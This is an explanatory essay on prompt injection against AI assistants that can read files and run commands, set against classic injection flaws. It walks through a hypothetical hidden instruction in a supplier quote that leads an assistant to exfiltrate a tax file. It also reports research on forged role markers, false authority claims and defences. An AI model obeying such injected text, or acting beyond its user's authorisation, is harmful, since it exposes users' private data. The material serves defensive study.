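# Prompt injection in AI assistants with local file access, compared with classic software vulnerabilities

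## What prompt injection is and how an assistant with file access works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and that text makes the model act against what its user or developer wants. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because the text can be in a document, an e-mail or a web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

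Prompt injection matters more now that language models have moved from chat windows into assistants, which are connected to tools and take several steps on their own to carry out a request. An assistant on a personal computer can read the user's documents, change them and run commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the software-security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row. The ranking rests largely on practitioners' judgement, and recorded incidents alone would have put prompt injection outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would be about as low if attackers had easier methods.

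### How an assistant works

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding assistant that runs on the user's own machine. The program around the model gathers the relevant text into one prompt and sends it to the model. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Because the model can only produce tokens, it cannot open a file or a network connection by itself.

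Tools make up for this. The developer gives the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Codex's list includes a shell tool, which runs a command on the computer and returns whatever the command prints. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says "the model never runs anything on its own." Some tools, such as web search, can run on the AI company's servers. Tools for editing files and running commands normally run where the application does, which for a local assistant is the user's computer.

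The same page sets out the loop that results:

1. The program sends the model the list of tools and the user's request.
2. The model answers with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each call and collects the output.
4. The program sends the model everything it sent before, together with the calls and their output.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the model returns something other than a tool call, usually a final message to the user.

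A model's context is all the text it has to work with at a given moment. In Codex, the context starts with general instructions, the tool definitions and a message about which folders the assistant may write to and when it must ask permission. Any standing instructions from the user come next. These can include instruction files, which are text files the assistant loads when it starts work in a folder. The context then gives the current folder and ends with the user's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists four roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant.

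The context then grows with each tool call. Each new prompt repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest call and its output at the end, and a single request may lead to hundreds of calls. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set size. Until then, a file that the assistant read at its third step is still in the context when the model produces a tool call at its thirtieth.

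The model receives the contents of that file in the same stream as everything else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that software flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, where only special markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools. In Anthropic's interface, the program returns tool output inside a message with the user's role, although in a labelled block of its own.

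### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection becomes possible when developers combine their own instructions with text from an untrusted source, then rely on the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the instructions from the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives roughly this definition.

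In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a customer of a translation service enters a different request instead of text to translate, and the model follows that request instead of the developer's instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something into a document or web page that the system reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model, as intended, to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

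Hofer and colleagues give the indirect case a formal shape. In slightly simplified notation, the context is C(f, a). Here f is the part that the attacker cannot touch: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool definitions. The attacker's text is a, and C is whatever process embeds that text in the context, such as opening an e-mail. The attacker looks for the a that maximises

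P(y | C(f, a)),

the probability that the model produces the output y that the attacker wants. Two things follow from writing it this way. The attack is a matter of probability, so the same text can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. And because f already contains the tool definitions and the details of the task, the attacker does not have to supply them. Hofer and colleagues offer this as part of the reason why a single injected text could work across tasks for which they had not tuned it. It did not carry over to every model: text tuned on small open models failed to transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5.

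### Origin of the term

The term "prompt injection" came into use in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was given a passage to translate that contained an instruction to ignore the translation and output a set phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the passage might contain such instructions. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Within the week, people were doing the same to a recruitment company's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work.

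According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI safety startup found the weakness before Willison's post, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept it confidential until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), from the security firm NCC Group, also credits Jon Cefalu of Preamble with the initial report. The term itself is older than Willison's post too. He later traced it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022.

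In all these early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the text, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the text was invisible to a human reader. Other routes they listed included e-mails, images and text that a user copies from a website and pastes in without checking. They also noted that a model working offline is still exposed if it retrieves personal files or documentation that an attacker has altered.

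Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, and that the model could work out the steps. They showed that the attack was possible by demonstrating it on models from early 2023, but they did not measure how often it succeeded.

### Jailbreaking and poisoned training data

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, the attacker is normally the user, who tries to get a model past its safety training, for instance to obtain content that its maker trained it to refuse. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action that the attacker wants may be quite ordinary, such as sending a file. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still send a tax file to a stranger, because the only thing wrong with the request is that it comes from the attacker instead of the user.

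Usage varies on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained of seeing one term used for the other. By Willison's test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. By contrast, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats it as a kind of direct prompting attack. The disagreement concerns attacks by users, so it matters much less for an assistant that reads other people's documents, where the attacker and the user are different people.

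Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a model learns from. They require control over the training process, which, as NIST notes, makes them difficult to carry out in the real world, though there are documented cases. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after Twitter users' messages corrupted it in less than a day, and attackers have sent millions of e-mails to skew the training of Gmail's spam filter. Poisoning affects a model's later conversations, whereas injected text normally disappears with the context that contains it. Greshake and colleagues warned of an exception, in which the assistant copies the injected text into lasting memory.

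NIST sorts these attacks by what the attacker must control. Poisoning requires control of training data, and a direct attack requires the ability to send the model queries. Indirect injection requires control of a resource the model will consult, such as the control a supplier has over its own price quote.

### An example: the supplier quotes

Suppose a small-business owner has four supplier quotes in a folder and asks an assistant to summarise them on one page. The assistant can list folders, read and write files, and run commands, including ones that connect to the internet. The third quote contains instructions for the assistant to find the owner's tax file elsewhere on the computer and send a copy to an outside address. If these instructions are in white type on a white page, a person who opens the quote sees only prices and delivery terms.

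The loop then runs as follows.

1. The context holds the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. The model emits a call to list the folder, and the program returns four file names.
2. The model calls for the first two quotes, and their text joins the context.
3. The model calls for the third quote. The program reads the file and adds all of its text to the context, the hidden passage included. The program has worked correctly, since the user did ask for this file.
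4. The model produces its next tool call. The user's request points to the fourth quote. If the injection succeeds, the model emits a search for the tax file instead, and **this is the step at which the user's task is lost**.
5. The program runs the search. The call is well formed, and the user's account has every right to open the file.
6. The model emits a call that sends the file to the outside address, and the program runs that too. Security specialists call this exfiltration, the sending of data out of a system to someone who should not have it.
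7. The model may then return to the fourth quote, write the summary and report that it is ready.

Bolin points out that the output of such an assistant includes the changes it makes on the machine as well as its closing message. A user who reads only the message and the summary would see a finished job and could miss the earlier steps.

A different model, or the same model on another attempt, might treat the passage in the third quote as odd and mention it to the user, but nothing in the loop guarantees this. A defender could inspect the quote's text before the model receives it, or notice that a search for tax records is irrelevant to a summary of supplier prices. The defender could also have the computer refuse connections to unfamiliar addresses, which would work even if nobody recognised the passage as an attack.

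### The question for classic software security

An engineer investigating this theft would usually look for the faulty line of code, but might not find one, because the program read the right file and ran valid calls with the user's own permissions. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of complete fix. He prefers the older idea of the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks legitimate authority induces a program that has it to act on their behalf.

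That is still an idea from classic security, and it leads to the familiar advice to limit what the program can do. In OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the organisation's list of language-model risks, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and for putting enforceable controls around it. Alternatively, because the attack consists of ordinary language, the defence may have to rest mainly on analysing what a text means and how the assistant behaves after reading it. Software engineers already know how to patch faults, separate data from commands, screen input, watch for unusual activity and restrict access. Which of these methods still work when a language model chooses the next action?

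## How classic injection flaws arise and why they can be closed

SQL injection is probably the best-understood classic injection flaw, and engineers can prevent it reliably because of how a database reads commands. SQL, the language programs use to query a database, has a formal grammar, as every programming language does. This grammar is a finite set of rules that determine which strings of characters are valid and how each one breaks down into parts. In a much-simplified SQL grammar, one rule might define a condition as either a single comparison or two conditions joined by AND or OR. Another might define a text value as whatever lies between one quotation mark and the next.

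A parser is a program that applies these rules. It rejects any string that the rules cannot produce. It turns any other string into a parse tree, which identifies the command, any conditions and any plain values. The database then acts on the tree.

For the most expressive grammars, no parser can determine for every string whether it is valid. SQL's grammar is much less expressive. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson et al., 2011) points out that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all use "deterministic context-free" grammars. These allow expressions to nest inside one another, but the parser always finishes and finds at most one parse tree for each string.

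### A login query

Suppose a website asks for a name and a password, and its program builds this query from what the visitor types:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'rose'
```

(A real site would store the password in scrambled form.) The programmer wrote everything except `anna` and `rose`. The parser finds two comparisons joined by AND, so the database returns a row only if both the name and the password match.

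Now a visitor types `tom' OR '1'='1` as the name and `x` as the password. The program joins the pieces as before:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' OR '1'='1' AND password = 'x'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` ends the text value, so the parser reads the next part of the visitor's entry as SQL. Because SQL groups AND before OR, the condition now means "either the name is tom, or 1 equals 1 and the password is x". The first half is true for Tom's row, so the database returns that row whatever the password, and the site logs the visitor in as Tom.

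The parser correctly applied the grammar to a string in which nothing distinguished the programmer's characters from the visitor's. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, Su and Wassermann built a formal definition on this observation. Under their definition, an attack succeeds only if the input changes the syntactic structure that the programmer intended.

### The same query with parameters

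The fix is to send the query and the visitor's text separately. The programmer writes the query with placeholders:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its communication protocol, the database first parses the query text, then binds values to the placeholders, and then executes the result. The parse tree already exists when the visitor's text arrives, so the database does not parse that text as SQL. If the visitor repeats the trick, the database searches for a user whose name is literally `tom' OR '1'='1`, as OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, and presumably finds nobody. MySQL's *Prepared Statements* confirms that the values may contain unescaped quotation marks and other special characters. The defence therefore also works against inputs nobody has thought of yet.

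An older method, escaping, keeps the single string but alters special characters in the input so that the parser treats them as ordinary text. OWASP strongly discourages relying on it because the details differ between databases and it is not guaranteed to stop every attack. Sassaman and colleagues describe a 2006 example from PostgreSQL, in which a check that treated each byte as one character could accept a string as harmless, but the database grouped the bytes differently and ended the text value partway through the string.

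Parameters, however, can only stand for values. A table name or sort direction is part of the query's structure, so a placeholder cannot replace it. MySQL's manual includes an example that joins a table name to the query text before preparing the query. If that name came from an untrusted source, the query would again be vulnerable to injection. For such cases, OWASP advises having the program choose from a fixed list of permitted names.

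### Web pages and computer memory

Cross-site scripting comes from a similar confusion in the browser. Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes text with markup, including scripts that the browser runs. CERT/CC, the US computer emergency centre, and several government bodies warned in *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000) that sites which build pages from unvalidated input could accidentally include a stranger's tags or scripts. A script in a forum comment could then run in the browser of everyone who reads the comment.

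Output encoding prevents cross-site scripting by replacing special characters before they reach the page. The character `<` normally opens a tag, so the site sends `&lt;` instead, which the browser displays as `<` without treating it as markup. Encoding is harder to get right than a parameterised query, because the correct encoding depends on where in the page the text will appear. Many sites therefore add a content security policy, a list of the sources from which the browser may run scripts.

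In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, without checking the input's length, and the surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it. That may include the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who controls the return address can point it at bytes from the input, and the processor will run them as instructions.

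One structural fix is non-executable memory, where the hardware blocks code from running in regions marked as data. Attackers responded by pointing the return address at fragments of the program's own code, which the processor can run. Memory-safe languages prevent the overflow itself. *Countering Code Injection Attacks* explains that typical implementations of C and C++ do not check whether data fits inside an array, whereas Java checks and raises an error if the data does not fit.

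In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) draw one lesson from all three flaws: "detection lost and structure won". That is a fair summary of SQL injection, but it fits memory errors less neatly. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) trace memory errors back to a 1972 report and count roughly three decades of layered defences, none of them sufficient alone. One of these, StackGuard (1998), is a form of detection, although it looks for damaged memory instead of suspicious input. It places a known value beside the return address and stops the program if that value has changed.

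### How long the fixes took to spread

Jeff Forristal wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection in 1998, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). MySQL introduced prepared statements, its form of parameterised query, in 2004. Yet David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches, and he says SQL injection is now rare in websites.

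SQL injection has not disappeared from other software. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer product made by Progress to steal its customers' data. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI then urged software companies to review their code for the flaw. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that others had called this kind of vulnerability "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

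Each year the US non-profit MITRE ranks types of software weakness by how common and severe they are, using CVE records, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, and writing outside the bounds of a buffer fifth. SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year, though MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes such increases partly to growth in the catalogue and to gaps in the previous year's classification.

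These figures are compatible with David C's account. The catalogue counts flaws that people find and report in any product, however obscure, so it does not measure what share of websites is vulnerable. SQL injection also falls outside the top ten when MITRE ranks only the weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited. Still, parameterising a query protects only that query, and developers continue to write unparameterised ones.

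### Language-theoretic security

Sassaman and colleagues propose a general rule behind these fixes, an approach now known as language-theoretic security. They treat the inputs a program accepts, such as network messages, files or form entries, as a language. The designer should specify that language completely and keep its grammar as simple as the task allows. A recogniser, a parser that accepts valid input and rejects everything else, should then check each input before the rest of the program acts on it.

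The mathematical argument for simple grammars is that if a language is expressive enough, the validity of an input becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly classify every input as valid or invalid. Developers therefore cannot write a fully correct check for such a language, however much they test it. Sassaman and colleagues use this to explain why some file formats and protocols produce new vulnerabilities year after year.

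They also require that any two programs exchanging a message interpret it the same way. In one of their examples, an attacker requested a certificate, which proves a website's identity, for a name consisting of PayPal's address, a zero byte and then the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole name and approved it. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's.

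A recogniser for the whole SQL language would not catch the SQL injection in the login example, because the hostile query is valid SQL. Dejector, a tool from 2005, starts from a list of queries that the application is supposed to send and reduces the SQL grammar to the rules needed to produce queries of those shapes. If no approved query has an OR where the hostile query has one, the recogniser for the reduced grammar rejects the hostile query.

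Sassaman and colleagues go further and claim that a system whose inputs are not simple to parse "cannot in practice be made secure". This claim is stronger than the mathematics supports, which rules out a perfect check for some languages but does not establish how often an imperfect check would fail or how much harm would follow. If they are right, though, the outlook is poor for securing any system that takes instructions in ordinary English, which has no complete formal grammar.

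### What defenders came to rely on

Decades of work on flaws like the login query gave defenders a set of expectations about what a vulnerability is:

1. The defect sits at a particular place in the code. In the login example it is the line that joins the visitor's text to the query, and a reviewer or a scanning tool can point to it.
2. It reproduces. The same string sent to the same program produces the same parse tree every time, so a developer can watch the attack succeed before trying to fix it.
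3. A patch removes it. Once the line uses parameters, that flaw is gone for every customer who installs the update.
4. A test can prove the removal. The developer sends the hostile string again and checks that the login fails. One string proves little by itself, but the database parses the query before it receives any value, so the result holds for all other strings too.
5. Many attacks leave recognisable patterns. A quotation mark followed by SQL keywords is unusual in a name field, and a filter or a search of the logs will catch a good number of attempts.

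Many classic vulnerabilities lack one or more of these properties. A race condition depends on timing. For example, an attacker might swap a file after a program checks that it is safe but before the program opens it. The swap may fail many times before it works, so the flaw is hard to reproduce and a passing test is hard to trust. Attacks on memory errors can also depend on luck, because modern systems place code at unpredictable addresses.

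Logic flaws involve no parsing error. Suppose a bank's website shows the balance for any account number a visitor enters, without checking who owns the account. A visitor can then see someone else's balance by entering that person's number. Parameterised queries would not prevent this, because the query keeps its intended structure. The fault is a missing authorisation check, a type of flaw that is fourth in MITRE's ranking.

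Cross-site request forgery is in third place. In this attack, an attacker tricks a logged-in user into submitting a request that the user never intended. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* describes the request as well-formed, valid and authorised, and warns that traffic monitoring may miss the attack. The same would be true of the search for the tax file in the supplier quotes example.

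Recognisable patterns were always the least dependable of the five properties, since an attacker can rewrite an attack until it no longer matches. Sassaman and colleagues add that a monitor can miss an attack if it doesn't interpret each input exactly as the target does. Monitors that watch a program's behaviour have a similar weakness. Many learn the program's normal sequence of system calls (its requests to the operating system), and an attacker can do harm while staying close to that sequence. Defenders could tolerate unreliable detection of SQL injection because parameters closed the flaw whether or not anyone noticed the attack.

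Even so, OWASP advises developers to limit what each part of an application can do to the database. A login page only needs to read names and passwords, so its database account should not have permission to write. That restriction would still hold if a developer forgot to use parameters in a query.

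## Why a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data

A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which the database parses before any outside text arrives. The model performs the same calculation on every token in its context, whether the token came from the developer, the user or a file.

### How instructions and file contents mix

The model first replaces each token in its input with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Each token in the vocabulary has one such vector, so "send" gets the same vector in the user's request as in the third supplier quote. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that this vector contains no information about whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the model has to infer that from context. Models also encode each token's position, but position is a poor guide to origin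 because files and user messages can alternate throughout a long conversation.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions. To update the vector at one position, the layer gives each position it can draw on a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and sums the weighted contributions. Pant and colleagues split this sum in two:

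update = (weighted contributions from trusted text) + (weighted contributions from untrusted text)

Suppose the model is choosing its next tool call, and attention gives a total weight of 0.7 to the user's request and 0.3 to the third quote. The layer adds the two parts into a single vector, which has no label showing which part came from the quote.

If a designer set the attention weight on the quote to zero, the model could not summarise it, because the prices would not reach the output. The hidden passage about the tax file travels by the same route as the prices. At the end of the stack, the model produces a probability for each possible next token, without building a parse tree that marks the request as a command and the quote as a value.

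### Role markers are learned cues

The model receives the role markers in a prompt, and the XML tags that some developers put around documents, as token vectors like the rest of the text. Their effect on the output depends on what the model learned in training. That effect can be strong, but the markers and tags do not enforce a boundary as quotation marks do in SQL, so the model can still act on text that follows a tool marker.

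In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well such markers work inside the model. They placed identical web text inside different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell which marker was present. Because the text didn't vary, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. They then put user messages from real conversations inside tool markers, roughly as happens when a web page contains an injected command. Across four open models, the probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76–88% and never gave the tool role more than 20%.

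The same team ran 1,000 attacks in which a web page told an assistant to upload a private file. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe barely registered the command as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered the command most strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. Their results show that wording can outweigh a marker, but other experiments suggest that markers also strongly affect how the model treats text.

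A file can contain a forged role marker with the same characters as a genuine one. The tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, can convert those characters into the real special token or treat them as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments on InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in the output of tools. When the markers were treated as ordinary text, the attack success rate fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it fell by at most 8 points, apparently because the model could still recognise the forged message from its text.

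A careful tokenizer can keep the genuine markers out of an attacker's reach, although Pant and colleagues argue that markers are forgeable because they belong to the same vocabulary as everything else. This protection is the nearest thing to escaping that language models have, but attacks can still succeed despite it. On Llama 3.1 8B, forged markers succeeded in 98% of the cases involving a harmful action, and in 40% once the tokenizer encoded them as ordinary text. The same instruction with its role labels in plain words succeeded in 52%. Attackers who searched for substitute markers also came within 2 to 12 points of the rate they achieved with no defence.

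Zhan and colleagues also found a more ordinary fault. The standard tokenizer option covers only the tokens that a configuration file declares special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, about half of the distinct configurations leave out tokens that mark tool calls and tool output. A developer can correct that omission like any other configuration error.

### Why escaping has no counterpart

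Escaping works in SQL because the grammar gives a special function to a short, known list of characters. English has no character or word that turns text into a command. "Send the file to the address below" might be an order, a line in the minutes of a meeting or an exercise for a translator. An attacker can also reword the order, translate it or imply it. David C, writing about filters that block known phrases, says there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. An escaping function for English would have to neutralise every passage that could influence the assistant's actions, but those are often the passages that make the document useful.

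Some injections contain no instruction that a defender could neutralise. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an e-mail that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant may well be right to process the refund if the claim is true, but the same sentence is an attack if the claim is false. Removing such sentences would stop the attack but also discard genuine approvals.

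To test such claims, they generated 4,200 pairs of e-mails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. When the user had authorised only reading tasks, such as a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the e-mails that claimed authority and 50% of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference here, and the larger problem was that the model so often replied without authorisation.

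The unrevised e-mails almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an attacking model could revise them after each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by including false evidence that the user had already agreed. The assistant had no way to check that evidence, though a person reading the same e-mail might have asked the user.

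### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues try to formalize the problem of shared representations in a proof. They first ask how well anyone could tell, from a vector inside the model, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. This depends on how much the two groups of vectors overlap, which they measure by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test of a vector can produce between the rates at which trusted and untrusted vectors pass. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap.

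If half of the vectors are trusted and half are not, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV).

For example, suppose 95% of trusted vectors and 5% of untrusted vectors pass the best test, so TV is 0.9. A guesser who labels vectors that pass as trusted and the rest as untrusted will mislabel 5% of each group, which matches the error rate ½(1 − 0.9) = 5%. This rate measures how often the guesser gets a vector's origin wrong, not how often attacks succeed.

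At the input, instructions and data necessarily overlap, because a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. The token frequencies of the two sets overlapped by 52–55%, depending on the tokenizer. By the formula, someone guessing the origin of a single token without context would be wrong at least 26% of the time. A model's deeper layers can do better because they have the whole context.

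The theorem's security property, semantic-faithful control, requires a model to make the same control decisions after reading either of two pieces of untrusted text that have the same meaning. These decisions include whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call and whether to write to memory. One text might be a translation of the other, or the same text with unusual characters or with a meaningless string at the end.

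The proof then combines three premises:

1. Untrusted text reaches the computation that produces control decisions, through attention.
2. The model can recover the origin of text only from shared representations, where some error is unavoidable.
3. A meaning has a practically unlimited number of encodings, while training covers a finite number of them and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the rest alike.

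Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control. They exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention strictly blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and systems in which outside software authorises the tool calls.

### How much the theorem establishes

The second premise is the weakest. In the deeper layers, the vector for "send" in the quote can differ from the vector for "send" in the request, because attention has added different context to each. Instructions and data therefore need not overlap in these layers, but Pant and colleagues assume that they do. To support this assumption, they measured the distance between system prompts and user messages at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell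 to 0.76 at the last layer. They interpret this as partial separation that does not persist.

However, they measured distance by maximum mean discrepancy rather than TV. Two groups that do not overlap at all can still have a moderate score on that measure, so the figures do not show that TV stays below 1. The comparison also does not quite match an assistant with file access, where the user's messages are trusted and the documents are not. Zverev and colleagues found that, after several layers, a simple classifier could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens even in conventional models. But they did not test the classifier on text an attacker had chosen to defeat it, and the role probes suggest that an attacker can make a command's representation more like that of a user message. Overlap under attack is therefore a reasonable assumption, though nobody has proved it.

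The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee. A developer who has checked finitely many encodings cannot be certain about the others, which is true of almost anything a model learns from examples. The proof then treats an unchecked encoding as one on which the model fails, which does not follow. For example, a model that refused every tool call would treat all encodings alike, though it would be useless as an assistant. The theorem does not give a failure rate, so it is compatible with one failure in ten or one in a billion. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time. The length and tone of the answers changed, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not violate their property.

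A larger gap is that the theorem does not show that a model must be vulnerable to a plainly worded injection, even though the paper presents its result as the impossibility of perfect prompt-injection prevention. Suppose the passage in the third quote asks for the tax file in simple English, and the model obeys. If the model would also obey the passage in French or with odd characters added, it treats every encoding of the request alike. It then satisfies semantic-faithful control while sending the tax file to a stranger, because the definition explicitly allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect control decisions. The theorem is still useful for thinking about disguised attacks, which a model may handle differently from the plain versions in its training data.

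The argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian better covers attacks that use plain wording. A request for a refund can look identical to the assistant whether the department head really approved it or the sender made that up. Since the assistant has the same information in both cases, it must act with the same probability. If it acts 90% of the time, it carries out 90% of these attacks and blocks 10% of the legitimate requests. Acting less often would stop more attacks but also block more legitimate requests.

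This proof is also conditional, because it does not show that such a pair of situations always exists. If the assistant can check with the department head, the two situations no longer look the same. A human clerk who could not phone the department head would have the same problem, so the limit has little to do with vectors or attention. The limit matters most for tasks where outside text is supposed to change what the assistant does. In the supplier quotes example, the user wanted a summary, and an assistant that never sent files during such a task would be almost as useful.

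*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a third negative result, about wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The result assumes that prompts are points in a continuous space, and that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Somewhere between the safe and unsafe prompts is one whose output lies exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe. The wrapper does not change the safe prompts right next to it, so it cannot change this one either. The proof guarantees only this borderline case, which need not be very harmful, and does not cover systems that can reject a prompt outright, as many filters do.

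### Building the separation into the model

If the problem starts with instructions and data sharing one table of vectors, one remedy is to give data tokens different vectors. A second table would double the number of vector values to learn and require large amounts of text with every token labeled by role. ASIDE (Zverev et al.) avoids this by keeping one table and rotating the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. The model splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Ordinary software chooses which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, and nothing an attacker writes in a file can undo the rotation. The model then needs some further training to learn to use the difference.

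With the rotation, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing, whereas in conventional models this took several layers. With ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to the vectors instead of rotating them, accuracy also began at 100% but fell to about the level of a conventional model in later layers.

Attacks succeeded less often but did not stop. On one part of BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On StruQ, another benchmark, it fell from about 45% to 28% on one part and 36% on the other. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text ordinary instruction vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the improvement.

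Pant and colleagues say that the inseparability theorem does not apply to ASIDE, because ASIDE provides the unforgeable separation they call for. The provenance error is zero, at least at the input. But even with this unforgeable label, more than a quarter of the StruQ attacks succeeded, because the model has to learn to disregard commands in rotated text, and nothing in the later layers forces it to.

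*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in the attention step instead. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which calculate their weights separately. Research on the inner workings of models suggests that some heads specialise in following instructions. The method gives each head an adjustable gate for untrusted text. Suppose a head would give equal weight to the user's request and an injected command. If its gate multiplies the weight on untrusted text by 0.1, the ratio becomes 1 to 0.1, which rescales to 91% for the request and 9% for the command. Other heads can keep their gates open so the model can still read the document.

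The method trains only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The team then used a second model to write attacks and improve them through trial and error. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against SecAlign, a method that trains the model to ignore injected instructions, and 10% against the gates. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

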